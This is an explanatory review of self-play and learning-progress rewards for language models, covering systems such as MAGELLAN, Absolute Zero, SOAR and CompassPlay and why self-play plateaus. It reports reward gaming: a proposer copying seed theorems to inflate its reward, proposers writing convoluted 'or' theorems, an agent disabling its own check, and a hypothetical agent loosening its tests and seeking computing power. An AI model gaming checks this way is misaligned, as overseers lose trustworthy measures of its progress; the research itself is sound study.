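No agent can practise millions of goals often enough to measure its progress on each. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to predict its own progress. One copy of a small model acts in a text world called Little-Zoo. A second copy reads a goal with a description of the scene and predicts the chance of success. *MAGELLAN* keeps older versions of this predictor and estimates absolute LP on a goal by comparing the latest version's prediction with an older one's. The predictor learns to generalise across similar goals, so practice at growing a lion also changes its estimate for growing a wolf. As in CURIOUS, the LP estimates determine which goals the agent practises, and the acting policy is rewarded only for success.

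Little-Zoo has 19,531,250 combinations of instructions and objects, but about 92% are impossible, for instance because there is no water for the plants. Finding learnable goals by chance would have taken too long, so Gaven and colleagues trained on a sample of 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category. A method with expert-defined categories learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals as one group.

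The sample had about 5,000 achievable goals, so total signed LP was at most about 5,000. Most of that was for the simplest skill:

| Skill | Fewest actions needed | Achievable goals (approx.) | Share of possible LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 2 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Grow a plant | 4 | 800 | 16% |
| Grow a herbivore | 7 | 175 | 3.5% |
| Grow a carnivore | 10 | 25 | 0.5% |

In one test, the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants, which account for about 96% of the possible learning progress, but it could not grow any animals. Its estimated progress had fallen to zero on every goal, so it had nothing to guide its choice of goals, like the progress-guided teacher that failed on the maze tasks with obstacles. It had to find the next skill by chance, and a random choice picks a herbivore goal only about once in 140 tries.

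### Why endless goals need not bring endless growth

Suppose the robot arm has an endless supply of targets, and what it learns on one carries over to the next. It starts the first target with a competence of 0, the second with 1/2, the third with 3/4, and so on, and it masters each in turn. Its total LP is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2

The total is only 2, even with infinitely many goals. If the arm instead memorises a separate movement for each target, nothing carries over between targets, so each one adds 1 and the total grows until the arm runs out of storage. But if the targets are a tenth of a millimetre apart, the arm learns almost nothing of general use.

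Poor measurement can have a similar effect. Gaven and colleagues tested a simpler method that tracks each goal separately and assumes a competence of 0 on goals the agent has not tried. The agent could already achieve nearly all of the new grasping goals, so this method's estimates were off by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.01 for MAGELLAN. If a progress reward used the same assumption, the agent could earn it again for the same skill with every new variant.

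*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the breadth of a world from its depth. A broad world offers many paths, and in a deep one each skill makes more complex skills possible. Adding a thousand species to Little-Zoo would create a vast number of goals, but growing a carnivore would still be the last step in the chain of skills. Continued growth needs unlimited depth and a learner that can master increasingly complex skills. Teodorescu and colleagues also warn that an agent with limited training time may discover only a fraction of a large world.

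For these reasons, neither the number of goals nor total learning progress is a good measure of general improvement. Success on goals held back from training, as in the IMAGINE experiment, is better evidence.

### Agents that could change their goals or tests

An agent that could add to its own list of goals could raise N. If its test for success stayed strict, it would still have to learn something for each reward, though it might choose trivial variants because they are quick to master. An agent that could also loosen the test would not have to learn at all. The arm could miss a new target, then count any position in the room as a hit, earn an LP of 1 and repeat this with another target.

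The only remaining limits would be those the arm could not change, such as its processor speed and the length of a day. If each false success took ten seconds, the arm could be rewarded at most 8,640 times a day. It would get no better at handling cups, but faster hardware would increase its reward. It would therefore have an instrumental reason to acquire computing power, and its surplus might consist of processors rather than skills.

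This argument follows from the definitions, and the experiments with RIG, IMAGINE, XLand and MAGELLAN do not test it. RIG comes closest to a test, because one network both proposes the goals and scores the attempts, and it retrains on images that the policy collects. In principle, a policy could collect images so uniform that the retrained network would score every goal as nearly achieved. Nair and colleagues measured success by the objects' true positions, which the policy never received, and found that the objects did end up closer to their goals. But RIG rewarded the policy only for approaching its current goal, so the policy had little incentive to manipulate the network.

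The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that disabled its own check tampered with a test, but this raised a score its designers had assigned rather than a reward for learning progress. None of these four systems both rewards the policy for learning progress and lets it edit its goals or tests, so researchers can't use them to find out whether an agent would tamper to increase that reward.

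## Language models rewarded for setting themselves learnable problems

A language model can write practice problems about almost anything, so it is much less likely than the agent in Little-Zoo to run out of goals, but it still needs problems that teach it something. Since 2025, researchers have trained models to write such problems, usually with two roles, a *proposer* that sets the problems and a *solver* that attempts them. The proposer earns a *learnability reward* for problems from which the solver is expected to learn. In most systems this reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, which measures a problem's current difficulty but not how much the solver would gain by practising it.

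### How Absolute Zero sets and solves problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, set out to train a reasoning model without any practice problems written by people. Their model plays both roles. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. The solver has to supply whichever part is missing:

- In *deduction*, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
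- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program.

Suppose the program adds up the odd numbers in a list. For deduction, the solver might be given the list [1, 2, 3], and the correct answer is 4. For abduction, it might be given the output 4 and have to find a list that produces it, such as [1, 3] or [1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1]. Python runs the program on the solver's list, so any list that works counts as correct.

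For deduction and abduction, training goes through these steps:

1. The software shows the model six earlier problems and asks for a different one.
2. Python runs the new program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different results in two runs.
3. The model attempts the problem eight times, and Python checks the answers. The share of correct answers is the estimated *solve rate*.
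4. The proposer receives a reward based on the solve rate, and the solver receives a reward for correct answers.
5. The training algorithm updates the model on both rewards, and the problem joins the collection.

The collection began with a single program, which returned its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training used only code. Larger models gained more, with the average rising by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion.

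Zhao and colleagues compare Absolute Zero's score of 50.4 with 48.6 for the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8, so part of Absolute Zero's lead came from starting with a model that was better at code. Practice on self-made problems still came notably close. The models had also learned from much human writing before this training, so "zero data" refers only to the practice problems.

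### Three rewards for difficulty

Let p be the solve rate. Absolute Zero's proposer earns

1 − p, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

R-Zero, another self-play system from 2025, uses a reward that peaks at one half. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the formula as

1 − 2|m − ½|

where m is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct, so m is the solve rate as far as the system can tell. A third measure is p(1 − p), which Rutherford and colleagues used to choose mazes and other levels.

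With eight attempts per problem, the three formulas give the following values. The R-Zero column assumes that m equals the solve rate.

| Correct answers | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward and p(1 − p) rank these problems in the same order, while Absolute Zero's reward is highest for a problem that the solver got right only once. Yet Zhao and colleagues write that their reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty. The eight attempts explain most of this apparent contradiction. A problem that the solver has a one-in-eight chance of solving will defeat it all eight times about a third of the time, and then the proposer earns nothing. If p is now the true chance of success, the proposer's average reward is

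(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. The proposer's average reward is 0.53 when p is 1/8 and 0.50 when p is 1/2, so it earns nearly the same from the two problems. The average reward peaks at 0.65, when the success chance is about 26%. With 100 attempts instead of eight, it would peak at a success chance of about 4.5%, so estimating the solve rate more accurately would push the proposer towards much harder problems.

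R-Zero's reward has a different weakness. If the solver answers correctly once in eight attempts and gives the same wrong answer four times, m is one half, so the proposer earns the maximum reward. The system also treats the wrong answer as correct.

### Why difficulty is only a stand-in for progress

Zhao and colleagues say their proposer sets tasks that maximise the model's learning progress, but their reward uses only one measurement, taken before the model has practised the problem.

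Suppose the solver gets four out of eight problems right on each of two kinds. After practice, it gets six right on the first kind and still four on the second. Its learning progress is 0.25 on the first and 0 on the second, but before practice Absolute Zero's proposer would have earned 0.5 for either kind, and R-Zero's would have earned 1. Either proposer could keep setting the second kind and collect the same reward indefinitely while the solver learned nothing.

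Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, offer the best theoretical reason to use difficulty anyway. Under certain assumptions, they show that the improvement from one small training step has an approximate upper limit of

β × K × p(1 − p)

where β is the size of the step and K depends on how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in its weights. If the solver always or never succeeds, p(1 − p) is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. But a high value only leaves room for improvement. The actual improvement can be far below the limit, and K can differ between two equally difficult problems. The result also depends on the training algorithm. In GRPO, a common one, dividing by the spread of the rewards removes p(1 − p) from the limit.

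The LILO method selects existing questions and does not write new ones. At each step it typically draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). Foster and colleagues tested it with three training algorithms:

| Algorithm and training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps |
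|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, competition mathematics | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, school mathematics | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, competition mathematics | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, school mathematics | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, mixed mathematics | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column compares how many steps each version took to reach the best accuracy achieved without LILO. It excludes the extra attempts used to select problems. With PPO, those attempts lengthened a step from about 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps is roughly a twofold reduction in time. This is still a substantial benefit, and it shows that difficulty can be a useful guide for selecting problems.

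Foster and colleagues also found a case in which p(1 − p) was a poor guide to progress. They applied LILO to a small model that had already been trained heavily on the same questions. Many questions still had a high p(1 − p), but practising them barely improved the model. They suggest that it may have lacked capacity, stopped generalising, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones. In each case, progress would nearly stop even though questions of medium difficulty remained.

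Some questions, like the robot arm's target in front of the fan, stay at medium difficulty forever. Foster and colleagues give the example "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?" Absolute Zero avoids the simplest cases by rejecting programs that give different results in two runs, but the solver could still guess at random on a deterministic problem that is too hard for it. Foster and colleagues also point out that p(1 − p) doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* similarly objects that R-Zero's reward measures the solver's uncertainty but not whether a problem would help it learn to use tools.

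### SOAR: paying a teacher for its student's gains

A more direct method is to let the solver practise and then test it. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this with SOAR, a system that starts with two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The researchers first collected mathematics problems that the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon stalls on such problems because there are hardly any correct answers to reinforce.

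The teacher writes sets of easier problems with answers. For each set, a copy of the student trains for a few steps and then attempts a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is

accuracy after practice − accuracy before practice

This is signed learning progress, measured on problems that the teacher never sees. When the average reward has stayed above a threshold for long enough, a trained copy replaces the starting student, which Sundaram and colleagues call *promotion*. Before promotion, the teacher can be rewarded repeatedly for the same gain, because every copy starts from the same student. Afterwards, the starting accuracy already includes that gain, so the teacher has to find problems that raise accuracy further.

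Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on the hard problems together with the questions that had led to promotions. They measured how often at least one of 32 answers to a problem was correct. On problems from the MATH dataset, this rate was about double the rate after training on the hard problems alone, a gain of 9.3 percentage points. On another dataset, HARP, the gain was 4.2 points. Training on the hard problems alone did not achieve the same improvement, even with extra computation.

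The model could fail a problem in all 128 initial attempts and still be able to solve it occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in another 32 attempts. SOAR therefore made very rare successes more common, and the experiment does not show that it created an ability from nothing.

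The same experiments compared this reward with a learnability reward, which favours problems the student solves about half the time. Teachers trained on measured gains produced students with similar learning curves from one run to the next. Teachers trained on the learnability reward gave less consistent results, and some of their students' performance collapsed. These teachers' questions also lost about 70% of the original model's diversity. The learnability reward gives a teacher no reason to vary its problems once it has found a kind that the student solves half the time. Rewarding gains encourages variety, at least after promotion, because repeating the same lesson eventually stops helping.

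Questions could be useful without correct answers. Only 33% of the questions that led to promotions came with correct answers, although 63% were well posed. Teachers trained on difficulty gave correct answers for 55% of their questions, but their students did worse. Sundaram and colleagues think this is because the questions were less varied. They also found that the trained teacher had learned to choose useful exercises but was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems.

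SOAR comes closer than Absolute Zero to rewarding a model for improvement, because the teacher's reward depends on the student's measured gain over several updates. But the teacher can maximise this reward without any tendency to improve itself. A system in which both roles shared the same weights would come closer to full self-improvement.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because every reward requires training and testing a student. All the problems in a set also receive the same reward, so the teacher gets no direct signal about which ones helped.

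### CompassPlay: estimating progress without practice

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation to estimate whether practice on a problem would move the solver's weights in a useful direction. The method uses the *gradient*, a list of numbers for how much a small change in each weight would affect the solver's error on a solution. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

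Let g be the gradient for a proposed problem and g_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems that represent the abilities the developers want. After a small training step of size η on the proposed problem, the error on the reference problems falls by approximately

η × (g · g_ref)

The product in brackets is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. CompassPlay divides it by the lengths of the two gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them, a number from −1 to 1.

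Suppose a solver had only two weights and the reference gradient was (1, 0). A problem with the gradient (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.6. One with (0, 1) would score 0, because practising it would not change the solver's performance on the reference problems, and one with (−1, 0) would score −1, because practising it would make that performance worse. All three could have a solve rate of one half, so a reward based on difficulty would be the same for each.

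The cosine ignores how much the solver would learn. A gradient of (6, 8) also scores 0.6, although with the same step size η it would reduce the reference error ten times as much as (0.6, 0.8). The undivided product is a closer estimate of learning progress, but in a test with one run of each version, it averaged 56.0% on coding and 45.2% on mathematics, compared with 58.3% and 48.1% for the cosine. One possible reason is that the proposer can raise the undivided product by finding problems with large gradients, even if those gradients are no better aimed at the reference problems.

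CompassPlay still filters problems by difficulty. A problem is eligible for the alignment reward only if the solver succeeds in some but not all of its eight attempts.

### How much the proposer's reward matters

Researchers can find out what the proposer's reward contributes by training the solver alone and changing nothing else. Zhao and colleagues did this with the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. *CompassPlay* reports a similar comparison with the coding version, using Absolute Zero's training loop and 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The proposer never saw these problems, and the solver practised only on code.

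| Experiment | Before training | Solver trained alone | With difficulty reward | With alignment reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, coding and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | Not tested |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| *CompassPlay*, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 50.4 |

In the first experiment, the model gained 5.6 points without a proposer reward and 7.0 with one, so about 80% of the improvement did not depend on rewarding the proposer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the proposer may not be the most critical part of their system. Showing the proposer earlier problems and asking it for something different mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 without this step.

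The second experiment gives a similar result for coding, but it gives no sign that rewarding difficulty helped with mathematics. The difficulty reward scored 0.3 points lower there than no proposer reward. This difference is far too small to interpret, because the score without a proposer reward comes from a single run and the three runs with the difficulty reward varied by about a point.

The proposer and solver share weights in these systems, so training only the solver also changes the problems the proposer sets. *OpenSIR* (2025) reports that keeping the proposer at its initial state did more harm. The solver's solve rate fell from 72% to 65%, further from the intended 70%, and its performance dropped. A proposer may therefore need to change as the solver learns, even if it doesn't need its own reward.

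The alignment reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, and did better on all eight tests. The coding gain is more reliable. Assuming the three runs of each version are independent, it was about 3.5 times its standard error, compared with 1.5 times for mathematics. The reference problems also came with human-written solutions, which Absolute Zero doesn't use, so the proposer had better information as well as a different reward.

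Computing the gradients for the alignment reward takes time, so a full run used 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both had used up to 69 GPU-hours, the alignment reward led by only about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. At 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both. An alignment reward therefore looks most useful to developers with enough computing time for the longer run.

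*CompassPlay* also compares its method with a reimplementation of SOAR, which had no public code available. The reimplementation used 109 GPU-hours for only 20 rounds and finished at 42.2 on coding and 33.2 on mathematics, below the untrained model. This confirms that measuring gains directly takes a lot of computation. It is little evidence of how well SOAR works at its best, because there was only one run, the reimplementation differed from the original in five ways, and SOAR was designed for problems on which ordinary training stalls.

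### Copying the problem that defines progress

A second set of experiments used 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The proposer received a *seed*, a target theorem that the solver had already proved, and wrote a new theorem related to it. The reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the seed.

The proposer could therefore see the theorem that determined its reward. If it copied the seed and changed only the names, the proof would be almost the same, and so would the gradient. The cosine would be close to 1, its maximum, even though the solver had already proved that theorem.

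This is largely what happened. *CompassPlay* counts a new theorem as a near-copy if its wording overlaps with the seed's by more than 80%. By the 75th round, near-copies made up 96% of the eligible theorems. A separate check at round 39 found that 77.5% of the eligible theorems matched their seeds exactly except for names and spacing. With the difficulty reward, near-copies made up less than 1% by the 40th round.

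The remedy was to multiply the alignment score by a measure of novelty:

cosine × (1 − overlap)

A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 now earns 0.095, while a theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.2 earns 0.4. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. With the new reward, the system proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. However, its total by round 150 was only slightly higher, at 2,031 theorems compared with 2,010.

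Up to round 115, the version with both factors had proved on average 13.6 more targets than the version with the difficulty reward. The copying version had proved 3.1 more, and a version that rewarded only novelty had proved 7.9 fewer. These differences are small among thousands of theorems, and each version had only one run. The results suggest that novelty helps when it stops a proposer from exploiting another measure, but is a poor goal by itself.

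In the coding experiments, CompassPlay's proposer had no access to the reference problems, so it could not copy them. SOAR's teacher had no access to its targets either. Some problems with measuring progress remain even when the test is hidden. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which studies models that tutor students, finds that a reward for learning gains can favour either teaching or giving the answer, depending on how one measures learning. A student who has just heard the answer will score higher on the same question, but may be no better at answering the next one alone.

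### What target tasks do to open-ended growth

The total a proposer can earn from a difficulty reward has no upper limit. Absolute Zero's proposer earns a total of 500 for a thousand problems that the solver gets right half the time, whether or not the solver improves. As the solver masters one kind of problem, the proposer has to find another to keep its reward up. The reward therefore steadily pushes the proposer towards new problems, but not specifically towards useful ones.

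SOAR's reward is limited, as is signed learning progress on any finite set of goals, and falls to zero once the student solves every target problem. If the targets are a fair sample of the work developers want done, the incentive to improve ends when the student has mastered that work. Some surplus capability is still possible because the reward, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule, does not weigh a gain against the resources used to achieve it.

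Target tasks also determine which improvements are rewarded. A SOAR teacher would earn nothing if its student became better at chemistry, unless this helped with the mathematics problems, and would lose nothing if the student forgot its chemistry. Like an intrinsic reward, the teacher's reward comes from learning, but only from learning that improves performance on assigned tasks. Practice in these systems is therefore a means to an end, as it is for a robot arm that practises its grip to stack more cups.

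The solver's abilities outside the targets may grow as a side effect, even though the proposer has no incentive to improve them. In the *CompassPlay* experiments, a reference set containing only mathematics also improved coding. Some of the benefit of SOAR's questions carried over to a dataset it had not trained on.

Developers could keep growth going by replacing mastered targets with harder ones, but they would then decide how far it goes. They could instead let the system supply its own targets. CompassPlay's Lean variant partly does this by taking its references from theorems the solver has proved, so they change as it proves more. This removes the fixed reference set, but it also let the proposer earn a high reward by renaming theorems the solver could already prove.

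## Why self-play training stops improving

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that existing self-play systems for language models level off in long runs, and that in several experiments the solver has even got worse. They write that in principle nothing bounds the learning of such systems. A proposer can set harder problems whenever its solver improves.

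The hope of endless improvement comes largely from games such as Go. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that an opponent in a game cannot stay challenging without getting better, because the rules limit how it can win. Written problems have no comparable rules to ensure that they are hard for a good reason. A proposer can therefore keep earning its reward from a few kinds of question that happen to confuse the solver.

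### Fifteen rounds with a small model

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six self-improvement methods for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. One method was a version of R-Zero with more varied problems, introduced in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). In all six runs, accuracy on separate problems from the MATH dataset rose, levelled off and then fell. The table shows four of the runs.

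| Method | Best accuracy | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 43.0% (round 4) | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (round 9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (round 9) | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (round 8) | 45.5% |

Wang and colleagues built the basic loop themselves, without problem selection or a special reward. In one section of their paper, they call this run R-Zero, but their appendix lists R-Zero as a separate run that peaks at round 9 instead of round 4. They also say the basic loop began to decline at round 9, although its accuracy had already dropped to 38.3% by round 8.

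### How much is new in each round

To predict the decline, Wang and colleagues measure how much the training data change from one round to the next. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and answers. The small model then reads the old text and the next round's text, and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The cost of a token is −log of the probability that the small model gave it, so surprising text has a high cost. If ℓ(D) is the average cost for a set of text D, the *learnable information gain* of round t is

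C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1})

Suppose the average loss is 0.8 on the old text and 1.1 on the new, so the gain is 0.3. If the proposer sets the same kinds of problem again, both losses are 0.8 and the gain is zero.

If the small model matched the old text perfectly, the gain would equal

KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1})

where p_t is the distribution of text in round t, KL measures how far the new distribution departs from the old one, and H is the entropy, a measure of variety. The gain therefore shrinks when successive rounds resemble each other and when the text becomes less varied.

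In the basic loop, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before the peak. Wang and colleagues therefore stop training once the gain has stayed below that threshold for two rounds in a row. With this rule, accuracy averaged 46.3% across the six runs, compared with 39.0% at round 15 and 47.2% for the best round in hindsight. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer rose did slightly better, at 47.0%, but it requires problems with known answers.

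Despite its name, the measure detects novelty, not learning. A round of random strings would score highly after a round of ordinary problems, because the small model could not predict the strings. A proposer that alternated between two old kinds of problem would also score well, since the measure compares each round only with the one before. A round of new but less varied problems could score zero, because the rise in KL and the fall in entropy can cancel out. The measure gave a useful warning in these runs, but a proposer rewarded for it could easily exploit it.

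### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues blame the plateau mainly on proposers that exploit their reward. Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a judge of problem quality called the Guide. They tested it on 3,323 target theorems in Lean, with a proposer, a solver and a Guide that all started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

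1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proves at most half the time, and the proposer trains on its own reward.

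The proposer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, but it is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The Guide gives a score of zero to any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4, whatever its relevance.

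Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so the theorem's difficulty score is 0.75. If the Guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy, its Guide score is 6 and the proposer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A convoluted theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts has a higher difficulty score, 0.875, but the proposer earns nothing for it if its complexity is 4.

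Without the Guide, the proposer produced tangled theorems. Eventually, over 80% of them ended in "or" statements, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so a proposer can make a proof hard to find by hiding one provable part among irrelevant ones. This proposer supplied more theorems of suitable difficulty than the full system did, but its solver proved fewer targets.

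### How much the Guide helped

To compare versions, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of outputs generated, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, and C_mid and B set the position and steepness of the curve. A curve of this form always levels off, so fitting it to data can estimate where a ceiling would be but cannot prove that one exists.

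| Version | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.1% |
| No Guide | 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Not given; proved fewer targets than either version above |
| No Guide, and proposer not shown the targets | Not given; no better than reinforcement learning alone |

The full system's ceiling was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Bailey and colleagues do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, but either way the version without the Guide achieved roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain. The Guide added 1.6 points, only slightly more than the 1.1% by which the estimates varied when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The collapse into "or" statements was therefore conspicuous but did little harm in this experiment, and showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more.

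The Guide also depended on human help. Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and looked for flaws. A proposer might later find an exploit that those rules don't cover, and the Guide could not adapt because it does not learn during training.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. However, the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, and a target counted as proved if any attempt succeeded. The comparison shows how much long practice can achieve on a fixed set of theorems, but the smaller model may not be better at proving new ones.

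### Repetitive problems

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition. In their tests of the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 after three iterations to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. A separate language model classified 71% of new questions as repeats of earlier ones at first, and 84% by the end. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares only the wording of questions within the same batch, so it can miss a repeated puzzle in which chickens and rabbits have been replaced by cars and wheels.

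R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that would solve it, and penalises programs similar to those from any earlier iteration. It reached 52.6 after five iterations and was still improving. In Wang and colleagues' longer runs, however, the added variety raised R-Diverse's peak about one point above R-Zero's but did not prevent a later decline of about 4.4 points, the same as R-Zero's.

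Dineen and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, *vocabulary dropout*. Each time the proposer writes a batch of problems, the software blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary to keep it from relying on a fixed template. With 25% blocked, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter solver rose from 39.4 to 43.8. A 4-billion-parameter solver gained one point with 15% blocked and lost 1.8 with 25%, perhaps because the smaller proposer could not find good substitutes for so many words.

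Varied problems could also have helped because their answers were more accurate. To rule this out, Dineen and colleagues kept only the problems whose answers another model had confirmed. A fresh model trained on the remaining problems from vocabulary dropout scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 when trained on those from ordinary R-Zero. This is the most direct evidence that a narrow set of problems holds a solver back. Most of the narrowing occurred between the first and second iterations, so a remedy introduced after that might come too late.

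### A solver with too few answers

Self-play can also stop improving when the solver's answers become too similar. Bailey and colleagues tried a different training algorithm, CISPO, which soon made the solver give nearly the same answer every time. Such a solver tends to prove a theorem in all eight attempts or in none, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. The proposer therefore could not learn, and the system did no better than CISPO without self-play.

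Wang and colleagues measured a similar loss in their basic loop by collecting eight solutions to each of 500 problems. Between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The share of problems that the model solved at least once fell from 75% to 56%, so it lost the ability to solve some problems and found fewer ways to solve others.

### Running out of information

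Wang and colleagues also propose a general limit. Let X be whatever the model is supposed to learn and P_t the model after round t. If the model generates its data and trains on them without any outside signal about X, then

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

where I is the amount of information the model contains about X. A model that has never encountered the capital of some country cannot discover it by questioning itself.

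This limit does not apply when Python or Lean checks the answers, because the checker supplies outside information. According to Wang and colleagues' appendix, even their basic loop compared answers with the true ones, so the inequality cannot explain why that loop declined. The inequality also does not account for computation. The rules of multiplication already determine every product, so a model that has learned them gains no information in this sense from practice, but it can become much more accurate. The limit is therefore more serious for learning facts than for improving skills.

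Outside data can still help after self-play training has stalled. Wang and colleagues stopped self-play when their measure became low, then continued training on problems from public collections, choosing new ones that resembled the model's failures. This raised the average mathematics score from 53.6 to 55.7.

These explanations can all apply to the same run. A narrow solver deprives the proposer of reward, a repetitive proposer gives the solver less to learn, and both make each round's data more like the previous round's. Low information gain may therefore be a result of the other failures more often than a separate cause.

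### When the number of proved theorems can keep growing

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which self-play would not stall. It treats theorems as points in an infinite network and connects two theorems if every prover under consideration succeeds on them at nearly the same rate. A prover that learns one theorem can usually prove its neighbours. The proposer moves at random from known theorems to neighbouring ones, and the prover trains on those.

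In the simplest version, there must be a constant κ such that, for every finite set A of theorems,

κ × (connections leading out of A) ≥ (sum of the connections of each theorem in A)

The number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if a fixed share of the connections leads to something new, however much the prover already knows, and if the prover makes few enough errors on its training theorems.

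A line of theorems fails this condition. A stretch of n theorems has 2n connections by this count, but only two lead out, so the share leading out shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the prover can add only two theorems per step. A branching network in which every theorem has three neighbours satisfies the condition. A connected set of n theorems in this network has 3n connections, of which n + 2 lead out, so κ = 3 is always enough.

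No one knows whether real mathematics is connected in this way. The proof also assumes that the prover can learn each new batch well, which a model of fixed size may eventually be unable to do. Chen and Li acknowledge that the growing collection could consist of ever more complicated arithmetic. They therefore propose choosing new theorems so that many others lie within a few steps of what the prover knows, which would favour breadth over endless variations.

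### Larger models

None of these experiments trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and frontier systems are far larger. Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and decline when they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, and again when they switched to programming problems, so it is not specific to one model or subject. But size can change the results even within this range, as it did with vocabulary dropout, and Absolute Zero's gains increased with model size up to 14 billion parameters. Bailey and colleagues expect larger proposers to write better problems, but they have not tested this.

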